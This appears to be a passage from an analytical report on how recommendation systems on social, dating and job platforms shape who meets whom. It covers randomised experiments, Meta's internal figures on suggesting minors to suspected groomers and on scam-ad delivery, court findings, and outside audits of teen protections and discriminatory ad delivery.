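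After the launch, accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, compared with about 15% for most smaller accounts. The researchers found that the software suggested accounts roughly in proportion to their existing followers. The speed-up differed because large accounts had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts grow 50% faster and the small ones only 17% faster. In later data, users also accepted suggestions for the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

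The changes across the whole network were smaller. The share of new follows that went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%, and the share that the other person returned fell from 38% to 36%.

In an earlier test on IBM's internal social network, groups of about 600 employees received suggestions from different algorithms. Suggesting friends of friends again helped popular people most. Zhang and colleagues add that employees accepted these suggestions more often than any others but used the resulting connections least. A platform that judged the algorithms by acceptance alone would therefore have picked this one.

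*An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes a later randomised experiment that Twitter ran. Earlier studies had found that people whose contacts came from several separate circles were more likely to keep using a service. In 2016, the researchers tested whether this variety caused people to stay. For three groups of new users, they put 20 accounts at the top of the suggestions, drawn from one, two or three circles depending on the group. They left a fourth group's suggestions unchanged. About 500,000 new users had enough possible contacts to take part.

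Only about 2% of users followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts, many by pressing a button that accepted the whole list. Among these users, the accounts in the least varied networks were 64% more similar to one another than those in the most varied. But the networks of people who followed 30 accounts hardly differed between groups, because these people mixed the suggestions with their own choices. Suggestions may therefore have little effect when users find other contacts themselves.

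The three versions made no clear difference to how many people were still using Twitter three months later. As with LinkedIn, the correlation was misleading, because people who form varied networks differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they stay. A company that finds more abuse among users with a certain kind of contact could make the same mistake by assuming that the contacts cause it.

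### When the safeguard moves the risk

Interference is easiest to see with a safeguard. Suppose a messaging service tests software that stops suggesting teenagers to adults with suspicious histories, and turns it on for half of the teenagers. Without the software, each half would have 100 risky contacts a month. The software prevents 50 of these in the protected half, but the adults now see more suggestions from the unprotected half, so 30 of the 50 contacts shift there.

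| Risky contacts in a month | Treated half | Untreated half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| During the test | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Safeguard for everyone | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Releasing the safeguard to everyone would reduce risky contacts by 50%. Comparing the two halves during the test overstates this effect, giving a fall of 62% (from 130 contacts to 50), because the untreated half would have had 100 contacts without the test. The test itself reduced total contacts from 200 to 180, or 10%, but it caused 30 more risky contacts among teenagers in the untreated half, who received no protection.

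Interference can also hide part of a safeguard's benefit. If the safeguard keeps suspicious adults from collecting mutual friends, who make them seem safe, those adults may also have less success with unprotected teenagers. Suppose contacts fall from 100 to 50 in the treated half and from 100 to 80 in the untreated half. The safeguard has prevented 70 contacts, but the experiment shows only that the treated half had 38% fewer contacts than the untreated half.

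Rajkumar and colleagues checked LinkedIn's tests for some kinds of interference. They found, for example, that members in different groups received similar numbers of connection requests, and they argued that LinkedIn had enough members to replace any suggestion that another person's choices used up. But they did not consider competition for vacancies. If a new contact helps one member get a job, another applicant may miss out on it. The study therefore shows which connections help the people who make them, but not whether better suggestions would increase total employment.

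### Changing what gets randomised

One remedy is to randomise clusters of people who mostly deal with one another. If the service protects everyone in a suspicious adult's usual circle, he has fewer unprotected teenagers to turn to. Suppose only 6 of the prevented contacts move to untreated clusters, instead of 30. The comparison becomes 50 contacts against 106, a fall of 53%, close to the true 50%.

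The cost is precision, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information. A standard formula gives the number of independent people who would provide the same precision:

Effective sample = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of people, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike people in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than by chance) to 1 (identical). With a million people in clusters of 1,000, even a ρ of 0.01 reduces the effective sample to about 91,000.

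Another remedy, called a switchback design, is to switch the whole service between two versions, for example by using the safeguard every other week. Everyone gets the same version at any time, so risk cannot move to an untreated group. But half a year of weekly switching gives only 26 periods to compare, however many people use the service. Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. A ride-hailing company could switch its dispatch rule every few hours, because most rides end quickly. Switching works badly for friend suggestions, because a dangerous adult who meets a child in a week without the safeguard can keep writing to the child after it is back on.

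A platform can also split both sides of the market, so that people in each group can meet only each other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They used the same recommendation software in every group and changed only how much of the content each group could see. When 10% of viewers could see videos from only 10% of creators instead of 70%, they spent 12.3% less time watching new, unfamiliar content. In a group with only 2% of creators and viewers, the drop was 29.8%.

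This happened because a smaller pool contains fewer excellent matches. Shen and colleagues show mathematically that if a few matches are far better than the rest, the loss depends on the fraction of the pool that remains, and a larger platform does not reduce it. Their experiments concerned videos, but splitting up a dating app or social network could leave people with poorer matches as well. Splitting might also reduce risky contacts in both groups, because each dangerous user could reach fewer people. The comparison between the groups could then be fair even though both had fewer risky contacts than the normal service would.

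### Spreading attention in dating and hiring

Several recent experiments tried to relieve crowding by directing less attention to people the software recommended too often. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, 2026) tested a mild version in late 2025 on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese site where recruiters message possible candidates. For about half of some 6,000 recruiters, the software ranked candidates higher if they had recently received fewer than three messages.

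Candidates seen by treated recruiters had about 4% lower odds of leaving the site, but the difference could easily have been chance. Any effect was also hard to detect because Ute and colleagues randomised recruiters but compared outcomes among candidates, and roughly two-thirds of the candidates in each group had been seen by recruiters from both groups. When they repeated the analysis with only the candidates seen by one group, the estimate was similar, but the sample fell from about 20,000 per group to about 6,000. The remaining candidates may also be unusual, since those who appear to many recruiters are the most likely to appear to both groups and so be excluded.

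CoupLink, a Japanese dating app, changed its rankings for a whole region instead. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026), Sekiya, Otani and colleagues explain that the app mostly suggests women to men, and that a few women received far more attention than they could use. The team assumed that a woman with several matches on the same day would pursue only one, chosen at random. If she expects μ matches, the chance that a given match is the one she pursues is about:

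(1 − e^−μ) ÷ μ

This is 86% for a woman who expects 0.3 matches a day and 32% for one who expects three. In a simulation, limiting each woman to 1.5 expected matches a day reduced total matches by 21% but increased the number that women would pursue by 7%.

For two weeks in January 2026, CoupLink used this limit in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept its old ranking in two other regions. Women in Kanto received more likes, but there was no clear change in the number of matches or in the number of matches that women would pursue. Messages fell slightly, if anything. The results looked better when the researchers excluded the 0.1% of cases in which a woman received the most attention on a given day. But the limit changes who gets the most attention, so this exclusion may have removed different kinds of users in Kanto than in the other regions. The abstract's claim that the experiment confirmed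 the simulation seems too strong.

In Kanto before the change, the top 0.1% of women received 4.6% of all recommendations. These women returned likes exceptionally often, but their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did. This supports the earlier concern that software that predicts acceptance will keep suggesting people who accept nearly everyone.

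The same economists tested a related change on Timee, a Japanese app for finding single work shifts, in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026). Workers save job listings they like and are notified when the employer posts a shift. The old software suggested listings workers were likely to save, including many that rarely had shifts to offer. The new software favoured employers with unfilled places. In simulations, it raised the share of active job seekers who found work on a given day from 57.6% to 70.0%.

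Timee then randomly chose which of two neighbouring rural prefectures would get the new software, and for a month used it in Aomori while keeping the old software in Iwate. Aomori gained about nine more matches a day than expected, with an uncertainty range from nearly zero to about 18. The share of posted places that workers filled did not change, though it was already about 85%. The extra matches may therefore mean that employers in Aomori posted more shifts, or that workers who followed the suggestions took places that others would have filled.

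Sekiya and colleagues acknowledge that two prefectures are too few for strong statistical conclusions. If Aomori was going to have the better month anyway, the draw had a one-in-two chance of giving it the new software. Solving this problem would require more regions, not more days or users.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites an earlier trial that raised match rates in two dating markets, and another that made a dating market more efficient by controlling what users learned about demand. It also cites a case in Chile's school choice system where recommendation tools caused congestion.

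### Injury as an outcome

LinkedIn's and Twitter's tests show that suggestions can change who connects with whom. But the experiments above measured jobs, links, messages or continued use, and none counted assaults, frauds or cases of grooming. Like VK's live test, they cannot show whether harm rose or fell.

Injuries are hard to detect in these experiments partly because they are rare. Even with millions of members, Rajkumar and colleagues could not reliably separate the effects of weak, medium and strong ties on job moves when they compared members instead of individual connections. Serious injuries are much less common than job moves, and they may also come to light only after a trial has ended. CoupLink's trial lasted two weeks and Timee's a month, while a child may not report abuse for years.

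Ethics also limits what a platform can test. A platform could not justify giving a random half of its teenage users suggestions that it expected to be more dangerous. If it did not yet know whether a new safeguard worked, it could introduce the safeguard for one half first and count outcomes in both halves, such as blocked accounts and reports of unwanted sexual messages. It would still have to check that dangerous adults had not moved on to the teenagers without the safeguard.

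## Internal company records on who was connected to whom

A platform's own records can come closer to measuring harm than the experiments above. The company can see both accounts in a pair, whether its software suggested one to the other, and whether anyone has complained about either. Outsiders seldom see such records. Those of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are the main exception, because governments and school districts have sued the company and journalists have obtained its documents.

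### Instagram's 2019 study

In June 2019, executives at Meta, then named Facebook, shared an internal report titled "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented it in May 2025 during an antitrust trial over Meta's purchase of Instagram, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025). The company called accounts "groomers" if it had identified them as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram suggested that groomers follow, compared with 7% of those it suggested to all adults.

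Out of 1,000 suggestions, groomers would have seen 270 minors, compared with 70 for adults in general. That is a ratio of about 3.9 (27 divided by 7), which the slide gives as "nearly 4X", as quoted by Racket News. The ratio could not have exceeded about 14, because at that point every account suggested to a groomer would have belonged to a minor.

A state judgment against Meta, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), quotes a slightly lower figure from an internal document of the same month: "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens." Dividing that by the same 7% gives a ratio of 3.7. The difference between 26% and 27% is too small to matter, and neither source explains it. Unlike the 27%, the 26% may count people rather than suggestions, or teenagers rather than all minors.

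Staff also tested the feature themselves. Bridgette Norring, whose son died of fentanyl poisoning after meeting a drug dealer on Snapchat, attached extracts from Meta's documents to her evidence to a US Senate subcommittee. According to *Testimony* (Norring, 2026), Instagram put a minor among the top suggestions for an account that behaved like a groomer's in a 2019 test. Staff recorded the cause as "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended." The New Mexico court cites another test, from June 2019, in which users who followed minors' accounts received suggestions of similar accounts and saw photos of teenagers on Instagram's Explore page. Ofcom described this loop as a possibility in 2024, five years after Instagram's staff had observed it.

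### Whom the company labelled

Age could explain part of the 3.9 ratio, so the ratio doesn't prove that the software responded to grooming itself. Suppose people aged 18 to 20 receive 10% of all suggestions to adults, and 40% of the accounts suggested to them belong to minors, mostly from their old schools. If the figure for older adults is 3.3%, the average for all adults is 7%. Suppose also that 18-to-20-year-olds receive 60% of the suggestions in the groomer group. Minors would make up about 25% of that group's suggestions, even if the software treated groomers exactly like other adults of the same age. The figures presented in court compare groomers with all adults, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

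The way accounts were labeled as groomers may also explain some of the result. An account that follows dozens of children is more likely to arouse suspicion, and also more likely to be shown other children, because the software bases its suggestions on the accounts a person already follows. Comparing groomers with sports coaches who follow just as many minors would help separate the effect of being a groomer from the effect of following many minors.

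Mistaken labels would have the opposite effect. If a quarter of the accounts labelled as groomers were harmless and saw the usual 7%, the real groomers must have seen about 34% to bring the average to 27%, which would make their ratio 4.8.

Some dangerous adults probably escaped the label. Groomers often claim to be minors, and one Meta employee described the company's age models as "totally blind" to this trick, according to a brief by school districts that are suing Meta and other companies, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). A comparison of adults would not count a groomer who passes for fifteen. If Instagram suggests his account to another groomer, he may be counted as one of the minors.

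These doubts concern why the ratio was high. Whatever the reason, Instagram was suggesting large numbers of minors to accounts that the company considered predatory. If the company had already labeled those accounts when the software made the suggestions, it could have withheld the suggestions without knowing the cause.

### From a suggestion to a follow request

Over three months, Instagram suggested nearly 2 million minors to groomers, and 22% of those suggestions led to a follow request. Norring multiplies the two numbers and concludes that about 440,000 children received a request from a groomer.

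The multiplication is valid only if Instagram suggested each child once. The 22% is a share of suggestions, and the software could suggest the same child to many groomers. If it suggested each child three times on average, there were 6 million suggestions and 1.3 million requests. Those requests might have reached more than 440,000 children, or fewer if many groomers sent requests to the same ones. We also can't tell from a request whether the child accepted it or what the adult did next.

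The 2 million and the 22% both date from 2019, although the school districts' brief places them in 2023 and an opinion article, After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, repeats that date. The document extracts that Norring submitted give both figures together with the 7% and 27% from the 2019 study. The FTC's exhibit also attributes the 2 million to three months of that year, and PYMNTS, a payments news site, places both figures in the 2019 report. The brief's quotation, "nearly 2 million minors in the last 3 months", closely matches the 2019 wording and may come from a later document that repeated the old figure. Treating 2019 and 2023 as separate findings would count the same children twice.

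The 2019 study also analysed 3.7 million user reports of inappropriate comments. Minors made about a third of these reports, and 54% of the minors who reported a comment were reporting an adult. The other 46% were not, so a rule that only kept adults and minors apart would have missed much of what minors complained about.

### Adults suggested to teenagers

According to the school districts' brief, an internal audit in 2022 found that Instagram's "Accounts You May Follow" feature had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day.

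The figures of 2 million in three months and 1.4 million a day don't show that the problem grew sharply, because the first counts minors and the second counts adults. The label had also changed from "groomers" to "potential" violators of the rules on contact with children, which sounds broader. And without the total number of suggestions that teenagers saw that day, the 1.4 million can't be turned into a rate.

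When the FTC presented the 2019 study, Meta dismissed the agency's evidence as "out-of-context and years-old documents", Bloomberg Law reported. Meta's chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, testified that the whole industry faced the same difficulties and that no company had invested as much in addressing them. Meta said that in 2018 it had begun restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In 2021, it introduced technology to identify adults who had shown warning signs, such as being blocked by a teenager, and stop them from finding or following teenagers. Meta says it doesn't suggest these adults and teenagers to each other. In September 2024, it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and don't accept messages from strangers.

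The 2022 audit came after the 2021 technology, but both accounts can be true if the technology covered a narrow group, such as adults whom several teenagers had blocked, while the audit included anyone with a weaker warning sign. Settling this would require comparing the two labels, and Meta's statement doesn't precisely define the one it uses.

Facebook seems to have acted later than Instagram. According to an internal document quoted in the brief, Facebook's friend-suggestion feature, "People You May Know", was recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults "and vice versa". The plaintiffs say this continued until at least the end of 2023. According to a 2024 document that Norring describes, Meta began work on the problem only in the second half of 2023. Meta's complaint about old documents is therefore fair for the 27% figure but weaker for Facebook.

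The brief argues one side's case. In the 2026 *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the federal judge denied summary judgment and let one school district's claims go forward, but that ruling does not establish that the plaintiffs' figures are right. The simplest way to answer those figures would be to repeat the 2019 comparison using today's suggestions. In its statement to Bloomberg, Meta lists new protections but gives no newer figure to compare with the 27%.

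### The share that came through one feature

In an internal chat in October 2020, a Meta employee wrote that People You May Know "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". The New Mexico court quotes the remark in its findings. The employee mentioned the figure in passing, as an example, and did not explain in the quoted message how it was calculated.

The 80% shows over-representation only if it exceeds the feature's share of all new friendships between adults and minors. If that share was 75%, violating connections were only slightly more likely than such friendships overall to come through the feature (80 ÷ 75, or about 1.07). If it was 40%, the ratio would be 2.

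Another internal document covered roughly 8 million accounts that Meta knew had interacted inappropriately with children. MLex, a legal news service, reported testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that minors made up about 31% of these accounts' friends and that the accounts had found them through friend suggestions. The 31% measures friendships that people had formed, so it isn't comparable to the 7% of suggestions on Instagram.

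Facebook had produced a similar statistic about groups four years before the chat. According to a 2016 internal presentation, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2020, the company's recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Most of these joins came from two features that suggested groups to users. Facebook stopped suggesting political groups to Americans shortly before the 2020 election. In January 2021, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would keep them out of recommendations for the long term and extend the policy worldwide. This meant the company didn't have to decide which political groups were extremist, but it also made harmless ones harder to find.

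Both percentages include people who would have found the same child or group without a suggestion. Out of 1,000 violating connections, 800 would have begun with a suggestion. If 300 of those would have formed anyway through searching, the feature caused 500 connections, or 50% of the total rather than 80%.

The true share could also be higher than 80%, because Facebook's records would not show that the feature caused indirect links like those in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. The 80% is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the harm the feature caused.

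### What the New Mexico court found

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023. The case went through a jury trial and then a second trial before a judge alone. On August 6, 2026, the judge issued findings and, in the same judgment, ordered Meta to stop recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults in the state.

The judge found in paragraph 31 that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, if the software predicts that this will lead to engagement. The judge relied partly on Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, who testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", including adults whose interest is little girls. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described the same ability more favourably, saying that Instagram had become more sophisticated at working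 out people's interests and connecting them to content they liked.

According to paragraph 32, the software also recommends more children's accounts to users who engage with them. The evidence cited there is the June 2019 tests, the 26% figure and the 80% figure. In paragraph 149, the judge concludes that the most significant harm from sextortion, grooming and similar exploitation comes from recommended connections between adults and adolescents. Sextortion is blackmail, usually by threatening to release sexual images of the victim.

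These findings deserve more weight than claims in a plaintiff's brief, because the judge heard Meta's witnesses as well as the state's. The judge also accepted some of Meta's arguments, including that it had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit.

But paragraph 149 ranks the causes of harm without measuring them. An expert for the state estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. That number covers every kind of technology, and the findings don't separate out the children whom offenders found through a suggestion.

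The judge drew one comparison with a service that doesn't suggest people to contact, finding that WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, had not contributed to the public nuisance in the case. This supports the view that suggestions matter, but WhatsApp differs from Instagram in other ways. It has no public profiles to browse, and its encryption hides messages from the company, so abuse there is harder to count. A child psychiatrist who treats trafficking victims testified that predators do use WhatsApp to target children.

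### Scam advertisements

The most detailed records on fraud come from Meta documents that Reuters obtained. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the resulting articles from late 2025. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. It estimated a further 22 billion scam attempts a day without paid advertising, such as fake dating profiles and dishonest sales listings.

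The total reveals little about matching because it does not show how the advertisements were distributed. Spread evenly over 3 billion people, 15 billion advertisements a day would be five each. If 1% of those people saw 100 a day, everyone else could still see about four, and the average would remain five. According to the documents, people who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because the system that personalises advertising is meant to match people's interests. The articles do not report how many more.

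The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *DLCA v Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta's algorithms direct fraudulent advertisements to the people most vulnerable to each scam. A click shows interest but not necessarily vulnerability. Some people click out of curiosity and lose nothing, while a person who loses her savings may have clicked only once. Proving the allegation would require linking the advertisements each person saw to the money that person lost.

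According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. If 1,000 advertisers each scored 90% and the scores were accurate, about 900 would be fraudsters, and all 1,000 could keep advertising. If banning were the only way to act, a 95% threshold would make sense for a company that considered banning one honest advertiser as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

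Meta made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win the auctions in which advertisers compete for each chance to appear on a user's screen. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Higher prices should reduce the number of scam advertisements, but they don't change who sees the rest. They may also favour the most damaging scams, because a fraudster who takes $40,000 from each victim can afford a higher price than one who sells fake handbags.

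### Meta's objections to the scam estimates

Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view". He objected most specifically to a different estimate, that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He called this "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the company later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. The articles do not quote him disputing the 15 billion figure or the effect of clicking.

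Other records suggest Meta's labels can also miss fraud. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff decided only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets and job offers from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. An estimate based on those rules would have left out about 112 of the 146 scams.

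Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users stopped reporting when nothing happened. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent messages to users. That estimate didn't cover advertisements, so it is only weak evidence that users gave up on reporting them.

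Meta's experience in China comes closest to a test of what the company could prevent. In 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned material from 19% to 9% in about six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the company had always meant the team to be temporary. The fall and rise suggest enforcement made a large difference, although Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies at about the same time. The percentages measure revenue, so they don't show how many people lost money or whether the remaining scams reached more susceptible people.

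An internal presentation in May 2025 estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Involvement could mean that the software made a harmful match by choosing to show the victim an advertisement. It could also mean that a fraudster used WhatsApp to talk to a victim they had already found elsewhere, in which case the software did not match them.

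### Which records reach the public

Companies also publish figures voluntarily, such as Meta's regular enforcement reports on how common violations of its rules are. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that these reports measure the company's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. A survey can measure problems without relying on Meta's software to detect the offender. In an internal survey in 2021, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, according to the school districts' brief. The result cannot show how many of those offenders had found the teenager through a suggestion.

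Lawyers choose documents to win a case and reporters choose them for their news value, so both have reason to prefer an alarming slide to a dull one that shows a safeguard working. Meta could correct a misleading selection by publishing the full studies, including their definitions and later results, but it also has reasons to be selective.

Lawsuits also affect which companies the public learns about. A witness for New Mexico identified Snapchat as the main platform criminals use for sextortion, yet the best-known figures on suggested contacts come from Instagram. Racket News points out that the 2019 study itself showed executives were concerned about the problem. A company that never compared the accounts it suggested to groomers with those it suggested to other adults would have no such figure for a court to quote, even if its users were in greater danger.

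## Outside audits of suggestions and ad delivery

Outsiders can test a company's matching system without access to its records by opening their own accounts, or by buying advertisements and tracking who receives them. They see only what the company shows any user or advertiser, but the company can't choose which results to release.

### How a test-account audit works

In a test-account audit, outsiders create accounts with chosen traits and record what the system shows them. Suppose researchers want to know whether a video app suggests more adult strangers to 14-year-old girls than to 24-year-old women. They create ten accounts of each kind with the same settings, phone model and location, so only the stated age differs. Testers then carry out the same script on every account, such as following the same five singers and watching the same ten dance videos to the end. Without a script, a tester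 who lingered on one video could change what the software suggested next. The researchers take screenshots of the first 100 suggestions on every account. Two people who don't know which account a screenshot came from then classify each suggested person.

The ten younger accounts produce 1,000 suggestions, but an account's early suggestions influence its later ones. If suggestions to the same account are even moderately alike (a ρ of 0.2 in the formula for clustered experiments), the 1,000 carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding accounts would improve the audit much more than collecting more suggestions from each account.

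Auditors can answer some questions with very few accounts. For example, if a company promises that adults cannot message teenagers who don't follow them, one message that gets through proves the promise false.

### Instagram's protections for teenagers

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published by Fairplay in September 2025, mostly tested promises of this kind. Fairplay is an American group that campaigns for children's safety and stricter social media laws. Arturo Bejar, the former Meta director who testified in New Mexico, did the testing with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group. They set up accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents, and for adults and teenagers with bad intentions. The teenagers' accounts kept Instagram's default settings, and the team tested them when they were new and again after two weeks.

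The team rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a user could get around it in less than three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described. Of 24 features meant to prevent unwanted contact and conduct, 13 were red, six yellow and five green. Many of these features, such as filters for insults and a tool for pinning friendly comments, had nothing to do with matching, so the totals don't measure how well Instagram keeps dangerous adults away from teenagers.

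In March 2025, an adult could start a private chat with a teenager who didn't follow him by commenting on the teenager's Instagram Story. Meta had announced four years earlier that this kind of contact was impossible. It had fixed the fault by the second round of tests that summer but left existing conversations in place.

Instagram also kept suggesting that the teenage accounts follow adults they didn't know, some of them in other countries. Once a teenager follows an adult, the adult can send them messages. Some follow requests from adult strangers triggered a warning, but Instagram's own suggestions of adult strangers did not. The report doesn't give the number of suggested adults who were celebrities, such as singers or footballers, and a suggestion to follow a celebrity carries little of the risk of a suggestion to follow an unknown adult.

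The red rating for Meta's 2021 technology, which is meant to keep suspicious adults away from teenagers, is less convincing than the other red ratings. The testers found no sign of the technology, but they tested only whether an adult could find and follow teenagers, and a new account with a clean record might not trigger it. A better test would have several teenage test accounts block the adult first.

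Meta told reporters that the report misrepresented how its tools work, and that teenagers with the new protections had received less unwanted contact. Both sides could be right, since the protections together can reduce contact even if many of them fail. Fairplay acknowledges that it did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. The results describe Instagram in mid-2025. In August 2026, Meta agreed to change teenagers' accounts again as part of a $17.1 billion settlement, according to *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026).

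### Buyers and sellers of abuse material

The Wall Street Journal and academic researchers used test accounts in 2023 to study a network of Instagram accounts that traded in sexual material involving children. *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* (Horwitz and Blunt, 2023) reports that Instagram suggested apparent buyers and sellers to a test account after it viewed a single account in the network. After the test account followed a handful of them, Instagram flooded its recommendations with material that sexualised children.

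The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre, measured part of the network by searching for hashtags that its members used. It found 405 accounts that offered material supposedly made by the children themselves. A sample of 112 of these accounts had 22,000 different followers in total. Those followers can't all be buyers, since police, campaigners and researchers also follow such accounts.

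Stanford found 128 such sellers on Twitter, less than a third of the number on Instagram. But Instagram had far more users, so sellers may have been no more common there in proportion. Twitter recommended these accounts less and removed them much faster, which is stronger evidence against Instagram than the number of sellers.

After Meta's first sweep to remove accounts, Brian Levine of the University of Massachusetts looked at some of the remaining sellers, and Instagram again suggested new ones. Instagram also recommended abusive accounts to people with no interest in the material. Sarah Adams, a Canadian campaigner, viewed one for a few seconds to report it. Over the next few days, parents who had visited her profile told her that Instagram was recommending that account to them.

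Meta said it had set up a task force, blocked thousands of hashtags and begun work to stop its software from recommending potentially paedophilic adults to one another. It also said that child exploitation appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 post views. As with Meta's total for scam advertisements, this average doesn't show how those views were distributed among users.

### Harmless videos and dangerous viewers

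Sometimes an innocent item is dangerous only because of who sees it. In June 2019, The New York Times reported on research at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center into YouTube's recommendations in Brazil. The researchers found that the software gathered ordinary family videos of children and recommended them to people who had been watching sexual videos. A ten-year-old girl had posted a video of herself and a friend playing in a swimming pool, and it soon had about 400,000 views.

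A moderator who watched that video would have had no reason to remove it. It would have been harmless if only the girl's relatives and classmates had seen it. By recommending it to people with a sexual interest in children, the software turned it into sexual material for them and gave them a way to find the girl.

Earlier that year, YouTube had turned off comments on most videos of children after reports that predators were using the comments. After the newspaper's enquiries, it also reduced recommendations of videos that showed children in situations it considered risky. It declined to stop recommending children's videos altogether, because that would hurt people who depend on recommendations for their audience. Because YouTube still decided which recommendations to reduce by judging the video, a family video that looked safe could go on reaching the same viewers.

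An audit can test for this by changing the viewer but not the videos. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in Instagram* describes a Wall Street Journal test of Reels, Instagram's short videos, using adult accounts that mostly followed children. Instagram showed these accounts sexual videos of adults along with risqué footage of children. Most adults who follow many children's accounts are probably relatives, coaches or fans, so the software seems to have treated an ordinary habit as a sign of sexual interest.

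In 2025, Fairplay found a similar case on Instagram. The accounts belonged to girls who seemed to be under 13, and their videos usually had hundreds of views. A few videos had tens of thousands or more, and adults had left sexual comments. Fairplay concluded that Instagram's software was rewarding the girls for risky behaviour. This case is less clear than YouTube's, because Fairplay thought some of the videos were unwise to post. View counts also don't show where viewers came from, and some may have followed links that other people shared. Meta could settle this by checking how many views came from recommendations and what else those viewers had watched.

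### Who receives an advertisement

Ads are easier to audit than suggestions, because the platform gives the buyer a report on who saw them. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, used these reports to separate Facebook's choices from the advertiser's. They ran ads for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and permitted audience, varying only the words, picture and link. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black.

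Facebook reported gender and location but not race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They took voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race, and built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. If someone in Charlotte saw the advertisement, for example, they were probably one of the Black voters on the list. For housing, the researchers ran every advertisement a second time with the areas swapped, to avoid mistaking local tastes for racial differences. The white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

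These differences may have arisen because men clicked on some advertisements more than women did, and the software learned from the clicks. To test this, the team made pictures that were almost transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. Transparent pictures on stereotypically male themes reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for female themes. Visible versions of the same pictures gave similar results. Facebook's software was therefore using what it found in the picture to choose who saw the advertisement, before anyone could have reacted to it.

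The team also ran one advertisement with different budgets and found that women made up a smaller share of the audience when the budget was smaller. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a campaign with a small budget loses more of those auctions. Some inequality can therefore arise even if the platform makes no assumptions about who wants which job. But this competition can't explain the differences between jobs, because those advertisements ran at the same time and all faced it equally.

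Later audits found similar patterns elsewhere. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the method to colleges. Meta showed ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users and ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. If the for-profit college is expensive and its degrees are worth little, a Black student may be harmed both by missing the public college's ad and by seeing the for-profit college's ad.

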